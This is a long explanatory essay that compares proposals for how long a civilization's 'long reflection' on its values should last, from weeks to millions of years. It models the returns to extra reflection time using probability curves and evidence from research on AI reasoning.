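# How Much More Time Would Improve a Civilization's Moral Reflection? Decades, Centuries and Millennia Compared

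## What does it mean to ask how long a civilization should reflect?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which a civilization that is safe from catastrophe works out what is valuable before it makes irreversible choices. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford, did the most to promote the idea. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and Ord discussed it in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk that humanity destroys its own future. Proposed lengths range from months to a million years, partly because the people who give these figures are not always measuring the same thing.

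### Security first, then reflection

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then reflects on what the best future would be, then starts building it. Existential security is a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

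In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord compared the order to dealing with a fire. People put out the flames, then fit alarms and sprinklers, and only then think about how best to use what they have. The period of thinking could be "as long as it needs to be".

Whether risk "stays low" matters a good deal for a long reflection. Ord puts existential risk in this century at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have roughly a 16% chance of getting through a thousand years of reflection. Even 1% per century is too much for the longer proposals. *What is existential security*, an explainer built around passages from Ord's book, explains that at a steady 1%, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. The chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection would then be about 37%.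 Ord argues that the risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each century (0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90%.

As Ord describes this reflection, ordinary life and most kinds of progress carry on, and people hold back only from bold steps they might be unable to reverse. They can take such a step before they have a finished theory of ethics, as long as they are confident enough in its broad direction.

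Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson each doubt that the phases can be separated so neatly. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, summarizes their objection that eliminating nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about matters like global governance and space colonization, which are the decisions Ord wants to postpone. The objection seems right about some choices. A civilization may fix some of its values on the way to safety, and later reflection could not undo that. But other choices would remain open, and it would still make sense to ask how long to reflect on them.

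### Why anyone would wait

The main argument for waiting comes from past moral errors. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues. Yet Aristotle defended slavery because he thought some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. Wiblin and Harris add Kant, an early proponent of universal democracy who thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others.

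These examples are forceful because the thinkers were careful. If effort and intelligence did not protect Aristotle from moral error, they probably do not protect anyone now. MacAskill concludes that people today should put a lot of weight on learning more about what matters (moral information) and on keeping choices open so that they can still act on what they learn (moral option value).

The argument for waiting also depends on the premise that moral opinions tend to improve over time. Disagreement between later and earlier generations shows only that opinions change. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel challenged MacAskill on this premise, arguing that if moral progress is a random walk and the present has been lucky, another thousand years might bring a slide back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not, in general, a random walk, because many forces act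 on what people believe.

There is a little evidence that argument is one of those forces. MacAskill points to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who argued for women's right to vote and to a good education when this went against common sense, and treats these positions as something like successful predictions of their moral theory. The evidence is weak because the sample is small, as MacAskill concedes, and because the predictions count as successes only if present moral opinion is correct, which is itself in doubt.

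The risk of error justifies a long delay only if people might be unable to correct the error later. The case for waiting therefore also depends on lock-in, a choice or process that fixes some feature of the future so firmly that later generations cannot change it. Ord relies heavily on this idea. In his classification, a civilization that follows a bad path for millions of years while still able to turn back has failed to achieve its potential, but it suffers an existential catastrophe only when it can no longer turn back.

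Settling space is the usual candidate for such a moment. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill lists the widespread settlement of space among events that are fairly likely within present lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. A settlement around another star is years away even at the speed of light, so people on Earth who came to reject its founding values could do very little to change them. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across it. Settlers sixty years ago might have spread segregation, and settlers today might spread factory farming.

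A civilization could also make a less obvious mistake than slavery. The same essay gives an example from population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. Suppose a civilization creates a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, and the threshold is 2. A totalist scores that world at plus one trillion, and a critical-level theorist scores it at minus one trillion. Philosophers have not settled which view is correct, so a civilization that filled galaxies with such lives would not know whether it was doing something wonderful or terrible.

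### Years, thinkers and thinking time

MacAskill's best-known description of the long reflection, from the 2018 interview, has "maybe" 10 billion people debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years. It is tempting to quote the 10,000 by itself. But the description combines two quantities, and together they yield another:

- Calendar time is the number of years that pass in the world, here 10,000.
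- The number of thinkers is 10 billion.
- Thinking time is the amount of reflective work done, measured in years of human-equivalent thought. If all 10 billion people worked full time, it would come to 100 trillion years.

If the people were replaced by a trillion AI systems, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, they would do the same 100 trillion years of thinking in one calendar year. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) So someone who proposes ten thousand years of reflection and someone who proposes one year may be asking for the same amount of thought.

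It is less clear whether they would get the same result. Twelve jurors deliberating for one hour and one juror deliberating for twelve hours both do twelve hours of thinking. The group will hear objections that the lone juror misses, but the lone juror can follow a line of thought that takes longer than an hour. More thinkers help with work that people can divide, but a long chain of steps that each depend on the last goes faster only if the thinkers are faster.

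Some inputs to reflection may not speed up in either way. Raising a child takes about two decades, and so does learning how a new institution affects the people who grow up under it, however many minds are studying it. A proposal that gives only a number of years therefore leaves out most of the information needed to judge it.

### What more time is supposed to buy

Suppose a proofreader is checking a long document that contains 40 mistakes. She catches 24 on the first reading, 8 more on the second and another 3 on the third. The running total (24, 32, 35) plotted against the number of readings is a returns curve. The marginal return is what one more reading adds. Here it shrinks with each reading, which economists call diminishing returns. A sensible proofreader stops before the marginal return reaches zero, once the mistakes another reading is likely to catch are not worth the time it would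 take.

A civilization's returns curve shows how the expected quality of its values, or its chance of having settled some question, changes with the time it has spent reflecting. The marginal return is the expected improvement from one more year or century of reflection. The curve may look nothing like the proofreader's. It could stay flat for centuries and then jump, or it could even fall.

The usual arguments for a long reflection prove less once we separate the total benefit of reflecting from the benefit of reflecting for longer. At best, the argument from past error shows that a civilization gains a great deal by reflecting rather than not reflecting at all. It does not show that a ninetieth century of reflection adds anything to the first eighty-nine. MacAskill also observes that humanity or its successors may be around for billions of years, next to which 10,000 is "absolutely nothing".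 Even if waiting that long would therefore sacrifice very little, it might not improve the civilization's moral views.

The proofreader also has a standard of correctness that everyone accepts, which a civilization lacks. What "improvement" means in ethics depends on a much older dispute. Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks, so for them a civilization's values improve when they come closer to the truth, much as its physics does. Anti-realists deny that such answers exist. For them, values improve as they come closer to those people would endorse after reflecting under better conditions, such as with more information and time. Philosophers often call these idealized values.

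People can want a long reflection whether they think ethics is objective or subjective. *For A Deep Reflection* draws a comparison with beauty, since a person who thinks beauty is subjective can still believe that careful thought is the best way to make something beautiful. Ord, talking to Wiblin and colleagues, also allows for both possibilities. He wants people to find the truth about ethics, or "the closest thing to truth that there is". If ethics turns out to be more a matter of what people like, he expects some disagreements to be impossible to resolve, and he would then aim for the best compromise available. His standard in either case is a consensus that people in a thousand years could be expected to share.

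For a realist, there is a single returns curve, but no reliable way to tell where a civilization is on it, since nobody can check current opinion against the moral truth. An anti-realist may have to choose among several curves. Stefan Torges (2026), in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?*, points out that there is no single privileged procedure for working out what a person would value on reflection, and that different procedures might give different answers. A century of reflection could then count as progress under one procedure and drift under another. The question is still meaningful, because realists and anti-realists can agree on some improvements, such as dropping a moral view that rested on a factual mistake or noticing that two principles contradict each other.

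### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute about length concerns three arguments. The one that has most shortened recent proposals is that AI can compress the time needed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If it can do the same for moral thought, a long reflection might be over quickly. MacAskill accepts this possibility in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where he writes that the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". It is one reason he now prefers the broader notion of viatopia, his term for a state of society well placed to steer towards a very good future without having chosen one yet. AI might reach a conclusion in a month that people would need decades to understand, so the time it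 saves may depend on deference, which means acting on another's conclusion without having worked through the reasons oneself.

Another argument for a short wait is that more time doesn't help with unanswerable questions. Torges suggests that even superintelligent systems may quickly reach a limit on some questions, such as whether the world is a simulation, because there is little further evidence to find. A thousand years of work on such a question might add no more than the first week did. People dispute how many of the deep questions about value are like this, and whether anyone could recognize one without first spending a long time on it.

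The remaining argument for a long wait is that some questions of value need generations of lived experience. Torges separates learning, which is coming to hold more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which is changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning enormously, but Torges argues that becoming takes engagement, experience and practice, and so happens over a human lifetime, or arguably several generations. If that is right, a civilization could do its 100 trillion years of thinking in one calendar year and still have most of the becoming ahead of it.

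## How long have people said it should last, and why?

The best-known proposals from 2018 to 2020 were all for centuries or more, and most were for millennia. By 2026, some supporters of the idea were talking about a few years, or even months.

### The early figures

MacAskill gave two very different figures in 2018. In his conversation with Wiblin and Harris, he gave a figure of 10,000 years and also spoke more loosely of "tens of thousands of years". On a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he suggested "a million years or something", a hundred times longer than 10,000 years. He hedged both figures, and joked on the podcast that it was unsurprising for a philosopher to suggest a million years of philosophy.

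A year later, Hilary Greaves and colleagues included the idea in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, citing MacAskill's 2018 remarks as an informal source. They wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years", a phrase that *Long reflection* also quotes, and allowed that people might have improved cognitive abilities by then. They asked whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that would warrant such a long period, but didn't claim that it should undertake one.

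Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, gave a wider range in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He argued that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and he listed five ways this might happen. In one, everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space, and humans, "maybe with help from AIs", spend thousands or millions of years on the questions.

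When a reader questioned the length, Dai replied that he thought he had got it from MacAskill's interview with Wiblin. He himself thought humanity would fairly likely need at least a hundred years. He added that a hundred years is not very different from thousands or millions "from a strategic perspective", presumably because even a century-long halt would be extremely hard to arrange.

So four of the five early figures come at least partly from what MacAskill said in interviews in 2018. Someone who saw them separately could easily think several people had reached similar answers independently.

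In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on reflection before humanity commits to one vision of its future. He modeled this on the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields continued for several centuries. He thought people could take even longer to decide whether and how to settle other galaxies, since the journey would take millions of years.

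### Is 10,000 years cheap?

MacAskill's main reason for such long periods was that they would use up very little of the future. He compared civilization to a person deciding how long to think before choosing a career. Wiblin suggested thinking for at least a few minutes, or 0.1% of the whole time. MacAskill replied that for a civilization with a vast future, the equivalent of a few minutes is tens of thousands of years.

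The arithmetic is about right under favorable assumptions. If a career lasts 80,000 hours and civilization lasts 5 billion years, 10,000 years of reflection is the same share of civilization's lifetime as about ten minutes is of the career.

But Wiblin's 0.1% gives very different lengths, 80 hours of the career and 5 million years of the civilization. The length also depends on how long the future is. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, MacAskill said that Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, and that the stars will burn for about a hundred trillion. 0.1% would be 500,000 to a million years for Earth and 100 billion years for the stars. Nobody proposes a reflection of 100 billion years, and even Dai, with his wide range, thought it unlikely that humanity would need billions. A fixed share of the future is therefore a poor way to choose a length.

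The argument from proportion does help us estimate how much value is lost by waiting. If a civilization has a billion good years ahead of it and loses one year's worth of value for each year it waits, waiting 10,000 years loses 0.001% of the total, and 0.0009% of the total is lost by waiting 10,000 years instead of 1,000. If the extra 9,000 years made the future even 0.01% better in expectation, the gain would be about eleven times the loss. This is a serious objection to the view that a delay of millennia is obviously excessive.

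But a small loss from delay doesn't show that the extra 9,000 years would improve anything, and this simple calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe during the wait.

The million-year figure rests on the same kind of reasoning. The podcast's host asked MacAskill about astronomical waste, the value a civilization loses while the universe's resources go unused. MacAskill said this informed his view, but even a million years is "very little time indeed" on the relevant timescales.

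None of the five early figures is based on an estimate of what the extra time would achieve. MacAskill argued that civilization could spare the time, Greaves and colleagues posed a question, and Dai borrowed a range and then offered a guess. Ord's comparison with the Renaissance comes closest, because it is a precedent for how long large intellectual changes take. But it is a single case, and we can't tell from it whether a tenth century would add as much as the third. His point about other galaxies is another argument from proportion.

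The early figures are probably most fairly read as claims about how long it would be worth waiting if the questions turned out to need it, rather than predictions of how long answering them will take. Read that way, 10,000 years is quite defensible.

### From millennia to months

One early public sign of the change is a footnote in *Long Reflection Reading List*. Aldred (2024) noted there that the original discussion had been about 10,000 years or more, while newer, nonpublic discussion took seriously the possibility of "just weeks". He added that clock time is probably not the most useful measure, because many extremely fast AI systems would likely do most of the thinking.

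There is little public evidence for this change in opinion. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Torges gives his impression that thinkers in the field take weeks or months seriously, and he cites Aldred's footnote. In it, Aldred reports private conversations without naming anyone or giving their calculations, so outsiders can't check how they arrived at "weeks". Torges doubts the short figures because he thinks people can't hand over the work of changing their own values.

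MacAskill's published statements are more cautious. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, which predates his January 2026 essay *Why viatopia is important*, he imagines a one-month global convention that writes a constitution for a world with advanced AI and can give itself more time. He allows that responsible decisions might take thousands of years if human decision-makers want to go through the whole reflective process themselves rather than defer to AI advisors. Otherwise, they might finish in months.

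The January 2026 essay, also from Forethought, gives no figure. It mentions calendar time only in a footnote, and bases this remark on the enormous amount of thinking that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain) could make available. MacAskill concludes only that it would be unwise to build a long duration into the definition of viatopia, not that reflection will be short.

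*For A Deep Reflection* concludes that a "deep reflection" wouldn't take very long, because it suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve much more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. It also dismisses a 1,000-year freeze on progress as untenable.

That conclusion also requires an assumption about how much reflection is enough. Suppose AI could do 1,000 years' worth of human reflection in three years. Reflection that would take humans 10,000 years would then take 30 years with AI, and reflection that would take humans a million years would take 3,000. Faster AI would shorten these times, but we can't calculate how long the reflection would last without knowing how much is needed.

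The term "deep reflection" doesn't specify a length either. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, defines it as a comprehensive examination of crucial considerations, aimed at finding a strategy for the best achievable future. By this definition, deep reflection ends when the examination is complete, however long that takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher quoted by Aldred, questions whether there will be a distinct period of reflection at all. He thinks reflection could continue into the deep future as new questions arise, in which case there would be no total length to estimate.

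### What Ord says he meant

Ord still favours millennia, as he explained in comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026). The essay argues that humans are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies and will need a long time to correct those flaws. Dai posted it on 24 July 2026, and Ord replied within about a month.

In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that the long reflection would ideally last thousands of years. He gave millions of years as an upper bound because he calculated that humanity could wait that long before it started to lose appreciable fractions of the future. Like MacAskill's argument from proportion, this bound is based on what humanity would lose by waiting.

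His case for thousands of years of reflection is that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have together produced dramatic moral improvement over that timescale. If humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and gives this messy process long enough, he expects it to succeed.

Ord points out that past progress often took place in very difficult circumstances, when few people were able and free to think about these questions and those few were often disconnected. He treats this as a reason for optimism, but it also makes the past three thousand years an uncertain guide to how long future reflection would need to last. If a small, scattered group achieved so much, billions of educated people in constant contact might need far less time. But if the slow part was changing institutions and habits, more thinkers might not help much.

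Dai also asked whether the long reflection should come before or after superintelligence. Ord said he had imagined it coming before, and he thought MacAskill had too. One reason was that humanity doesn't have to take the risk of building superintelligence. In an ideally managed world, he said, people would instead develop many narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica.

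He says critics such as Hanson are wrong to claim that he proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until, for example, people found a low-risk version.

MacAskill's 2018 interviews don't fit Ord's description very well, though Ord may be right about what MacAskill had in mind. MacAskill told Wiblin that the reflection would take place with "basically vast intelligence compared to what we have now". On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he wanted AI agents to do moral philosophy, present arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people made the final judgments. When the host placed the reflection after the development of advanced AI, and possibly superintelligence, MacAskill went along with that order. These AI agents might not have been superintelligent,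 but they would have been much more capable than Wikipedia or a theorem prover.

| Proposal | Length | Main reason given | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2018, with Wiblin and Harris | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | A tiny share of a future lasting billions of years | Far greater intelligence than today's, from an unspecified source |
| MacAskill, 2018, Future of Life Institute podcast | Perhaps a million years | Little lost by waiting | AI supplies arguments and people judge them |
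| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Settling space may be irreversible | None stated, though cognitive abilities may improve |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years | Philosophical problems are hard | Reflection follows AI, which may help |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more, and longer for other galaxies | The Renaissance took centuries | Before superintelligence, as he explained in 2026 |
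| Private discussion reported by Aldred, 2024 | Possibly weeks | AI thinks very fast | AI does most of the thinking |
| MacAskill, *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, before 2026 | Months to thousands of years | As long as responsible decisions need | Length depends on deference to AI advisors |
| MacAskill, viatopia essay, 2026 | Possibly not very long | Thinking becomes abundant | Superintelligence |
| *For A Deep Reflection*, 2026 | Not very long, with a few years as the comparison | AI could outdo 1,000 years of human reflection | AI automates much of the thinking |
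| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound | Moral progress has taken millennia | Narrow tools, before superintelligence |

MacAskill already expected a great deal of help from AI when he suggested a million years, so taking AI into account doesn't by itself explain why later proposals in the table are shorter. In the same interview, he said it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He wanted people to keep the final judgment, or to hand it over gradually, perhaps over a very long time. When he later wrote about finishing in months, he was considering a case in which people were willing to defer to AI.

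## What shape might the returns to reflection take?

To know whether 10,000 years of reflection would be much better than 1,000, we would need to know the shape of the returns curve, and nobody has measured it. Four simple models show how much depends on that shape. Their numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In each model, P(T) is the chance that a civilization holds the right answer to some question of value after T years of reflection. (An anti-realist can read "right" as "what the civilization would endorse under better conditions".)

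### The same chance every year

Suppose that each year of reflection has about a one in 200 chance of settling the question. The chance of settling it within T years is then P(T) = 1 − exp(−T/200), which gives 5% after a decade, 39% after a century, 92% after 500 years and 99% after a millennium. The second century would add 24 percentage points and the tenth 0.4. Another 9,000 years after the first millennium would add less than one point in total.

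This curve assumes what statisticians call a constant hazard rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same assumption to AI agents that can fail at any point in a long task, so their chance of completing it falls exponentially with the task's length. A reflecting civilization could instead succeed at any moment, and on this curve the chance that the question is still open halves every 139 years.

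This implies, strangely, that the civilization learns nothing from failure. After 1,000 fruitless years, it still has a 39% chance of success in the next century. Real people would start to suspect that the question was harder than they had thought. Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that the question takes an average of 200 years or 20,000 years. Their chance of success in the first century is 20%. After 500 years without success, they should be 92% confident that the average is 20,000 years, and their chance of success in the next century falls to 3.5%.

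In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) works out how someone in this position should proceed. Wu's solver can spend resources developing new approaches, some of which are flawed and will never work. A sound approach succeeds at a constant rate, but the solver doesn't know whether that rate is high or low, so a failure could mean a bad approach or a hard problem. Although a solver who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach, this solver does best by alternating between new approaches and old ones. After several approaches have failed, it becomes more likely that the first was sound and the problem is just hard. Similarly, a moral tradition that philosophers gave up after a century may deserve another look if its rivals do no better over the next four.

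### No idea how hard the question is

A civilization may not know even roughly how long a question will take to answer. One natural way to represent this uncertainty is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, here from 10 years to 100,000, so that the question is as likely to take between 10 and 100 years as between 10,000 and 100,000. For T in that range, the probability of answering it within T years is P(T) = log10(T/10)/4, which gives 25% after a century, 50% after a millennium and 75% after 10,000 years.

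Each tenfold increase in time adds 25 points, and each doubling adds 7.5, whether from 10 years to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The gain from an extra year is inversely proportional to the time already spent, so one more year adds about 0.11 points at year 100, 0.011 at year 1,000 and 0.001 at year 10,000.

People on both sides of the dispute about length could appeal to this curve. The 9,000 years that added almost nothing in the constant-chance model now add 25 points. But the hundredth century alone adds only about 0.1 points, and whether that gain justifies the wait depends on how much would be lost by waiting another century.

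The model comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on how to choose between problems when nobody knows how hard they are. *Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014), an Oxford lecture, presents the model, and a series of his essays gives the details. One of his example problems is to "write down a concrete description of our values". He assumes that people solve a problem completely once their spending on it reaches some threshold, and not at all before. If x and y are the smallest and largest plausible thresholds, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is log(z/x)/log(y/x). His rough test for whether a problem's difficulty is this uncertain is that no tenfold range of difficulty should get more than 30% of the probability. The illustrative numbers meet this test, since no tenfold range gets more than 25%.

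Cotton-Barratt doesn't think anyone's beliefs are exactly this flat. He offers the curve as a quick approximation for people who know very little about the problem, and they should drop it once they know more. For instance, if a question requires a fixed stretch of work, such as watching two generations grow up under a new institution, the early returns are zero rather than high.

Cotton-Barratt says that people who have spent z without success can rule out every threshold below z, but only if they would have recognized success. With the illustrative numbers, a civilization that had failed for 1,000 years would have a 2% chance of success in the next century and would need another 9,000 years to get an even chance. But a civilization might not recognize success on a moral problem. It might reach the right moral theory in year 300, go on arguing about it until year 1,000, and mistake its success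 for failure. It would then overestimate how much more time it needed.

Cotton-Barratt's z also measures resources rather than years, and the amount of reflective work done in a year depends on the number of thinkers. If the total amount of work grew tenfold every century, which takes growth of about 2.3% a year, each century would add the same 25 points until the question was settled, even though each unit of work would add less than the one before.

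### Steps that must come in order

Some answers depend on earlier ones. To decide how much weight to give insects' interests, a civilization might first need a theory of consciousness, then a way to test the theory on animals very unlike us, and then a way to compare an insect's welfare with a person's.

Suppose there are three such steps, each takes 300 years on average (with a constant chance of completion each year), and none can start before the previous one ends. The chance of reaching an answer by year T is then P(T) = 1 − exp(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = T/300. That chance is only about six in a million after a decade and 0.5% after a century. It reaches 58% by year 900 and 96% by year 2,000. Returns to additional time rise until about year 600, when the chance of success is growing by about 9 percentage points per century, and diminish after that.

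A civilization that looked only for final answers after its first century of reflection would probably find none and might conclude that reflection doesn't work. Intermediate steps would be a better measure of progress, since the civilization has a 28% chance of completing the first one in that century.

Economists have found a different reason for a slow start. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When someone has a limited number of options, each is usually best over a range of beliefs, so information that shifts their beliefs only within that range doesn't change what they do.

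Suppose a civilization is 70% confident that its plan for settling the galaxy is good, and would drop the plan only if its confidence fell below 50%. A decade of debate that could leave its confidence anywhere between 65% and 75% would not change the decision, but a longer debate that could lower it to 20% might prevent a disaster. Because free information never makes an ideal decision maker worse off, information that is worth nothing at first but something later must have increasing returns somewhere in between.

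Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, show when the result fails. It fails when a decision maker starts out exactly indifferent between two options, since the slightest evidence is then enough to tip the choice. It also fails when information comes as a rare but conclusive discovery, as in the constant-chance model, where even the first year carries a small chance of a complete answer. They describe their conditions for the result as strong, but they also find increasing returns hard to rule out in any very general model.

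*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for the result that depends only on the information, whatever the decision maker's preferences are. The result can therefore apply even to a civilization that is still working out what it wants.

In his reply to Radner and Stiglitz, Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it can be expected to move someone's beliefs. He assumes that the person gets the most useful information of each amount, in which case returns never increase and even a little information is worth something. If the person gets the least useful information instead, a little is almost always worthless. A civilization could therefore avoid some of the slow start by working first on whatever is most likely to change its plans, if it can tell what that is.

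### Answers that get lost

In the first three models, a civilization that finds the right answer keeps it. Suppose instead that it has a one in 200 chance each year of finding the answer and, once found, a one in 2,000 chance each year of losing it for good, perhaps through dogma or propaganda. The chance that it holds the right answer after T years is then P(T) = (10/9)(exp(−T/2000) − exp(−T/200)). This chance is 38% after a century, peaks at 77% around year 510, and falls to 67% by year 1,000 and to less than 1% by year 10,000.

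This result depends on answers being lost for good. If the civilization could rediscover a lost answer as easily as it found it the first time, P(T) would rise to 91% and stay there. A long reflection therefore becomes harmful when the civilization loses answers faster than it finds or recovers them, not merely because it makes occasional errors.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* credits much of past moral progress to large networks of people with different blind spots, who can point out each other's errors. A period of reflection that made everyone think alike would weaken this process of correction, even if nobody became less intelligent or less sincere.

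*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related worry, that a society sheltered from competition and challenge might lose its ability to seek the truth. The essay's example is Japan, which made no great advance during its self-imposed isolation. The essay answers the objection that competition tests ships and factories, not ethics, by suggesting that some moral truths may be closely tied to facts about the world, such as what happens when people are free to make their own choices. That seems plausible, but Japan is a single case, and Ord's version of the long reflection would let ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue.

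AI models sometimes give worse answers when they think for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, although they stayed accurate on standard arithmetic. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), small models sometimes became less accurate when made to keep thinking about maths problems, while splitting the same amount of thinking among several separate attempts kept accuracy steady or raised it. These results come from 2025 models working on short problems, so they are weak evidence about how often longer reflection would lead a civilization to abandon a correct view.

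| Years of reflection | Constant chance | Unknown difficulty | Three steps | Answers get lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0% | Under 0.001% | 5% |
| 100 | 39% | 25% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 500 | 92% | 42% | 23% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 75% | Over 99.9% | 0.7% |
| Change over the tenth century | +0.4 points | +1.1 points | +7.0 points | −3.0 points |

A civilization couldn't easily tell from early experience which curve it was on. A first century without an answer would be unsurprising on all four. After 1,000 years without one, it could more or less rule out the constant-chance model with these numbers, which gives that outcome a probability of 0.7%. But the probability is 50% if the difficulty is unknown and 35% if there are three steps, so the civilization would have little basis for choosing between those two. The difference would matter a lot,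 because its chance of success in the next century would be 2% if the difficulty is unknown and 17% if there are three steps.

### Many questions at once

A civilization has many moral questions to answer, so its overall returns curve is a sum of curves like these, and its shape can be quite different from theirs.

Suppose a civilization faces five questions that each follow the constant-chance model and take an average of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 years to settle. It can expect to settle 1.4 of them in the first century, one more in the next nine centuries, and one more in the 9,000 years after that. Each tenfold increase in time adds about one question. The total therefore follows the logarithmic curve of the unknown-difficulty model, even though each question has its own exponential curve, because the easy questions are settled early and the hard ones remain.

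In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models that made repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p) to the power k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law in which every tenfold increase in attempts cut the remaining shortfall by about the same proportion. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this to a small share of problems with extremely low values of p, and prove that a power law appears only if there are enough of these problems.

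Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields of research follow what he calls the law of logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has about the same number of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and hard problems are as valuable as easy ones. If people solve the easiest problems first, each new order of magnitude brings roughly the same total benefit as the last but takes ten times the work.

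The pattern also roughly holds when people can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them equally. In one of his examples, 100 equally valuable problems are each 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of work, the marginal return is about a quarter of what it was after 200 units, while the logarithmic law predicts a fifth. A companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), compares the law with data from real fields, including drug approvals.

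Cotton-Barratt assumes that no single problem is worth far more than the others, because returns would otherwise jump when people solved the big one. This is the assumption most likely to fail in ethics. For a civilization about to settle galaxies, the dispute between totalists and critical-level theorists could matter more than a thousand smaller questions. The civilization's returns to reflection would then mostly follow the curve for that dispute, and a long record of quick successes on easier questions would be a poor guide to them.

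### Can more thinkers replace more years?

In the constant-chance model, adding thinkers can shorten the wait for success. If ten times as many independent thinkers make success ten times as likely each year, the average wait drops from 200 years to 20. When steps must follow one another, the effect of adding thinkers depends on whether they can divide up the work within each step.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. People can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but they have to work through a hard one entry by entry. A starker example is a type of grid in which eight simple rules determine each row from the row above. No known general method finds row 1,000 much faster than working through the earlier rows, however many computers are used.

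Liu and colleagues rely on the assumption, widely held in computer science, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time can't be solved much faster by splitting them among many processors. They point out that this assumption concerns worst cases and exact answers. Many instances of a hard problem may be easy to divide. The search for an approximate answer may be too, which matters for a civilization that only wants to avoid a terrible mistake.

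Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, describe a puzzle on which short efforts are useless. The solver sees a tangle of links that form two separate paths and must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. Suppose each path has 100 links and the solver can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. In their simplified model of how language models reason, 99 lookups are always enough, but a solver with 49 or fewer does no better than chance. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tested leading open reasoning models on this kind of puzzle, majority votes among many attempts didn't help if each attempt was too short. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a milder effect on long tasks, where voting among a model's separate answers helped a little but step-by-step reasoning with the same amount of text helped far more.

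But the voters in these experiments never share what they find. If 100 people each learned one link of a path and then joined their pieces in pairs, they could trace the whole path in about seven rounds. Thinkers in a civilization can talk to each other, so they can shorten some chains that isolated thinkers could not. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against a million people reflecting together than against a million people reflecting separately.

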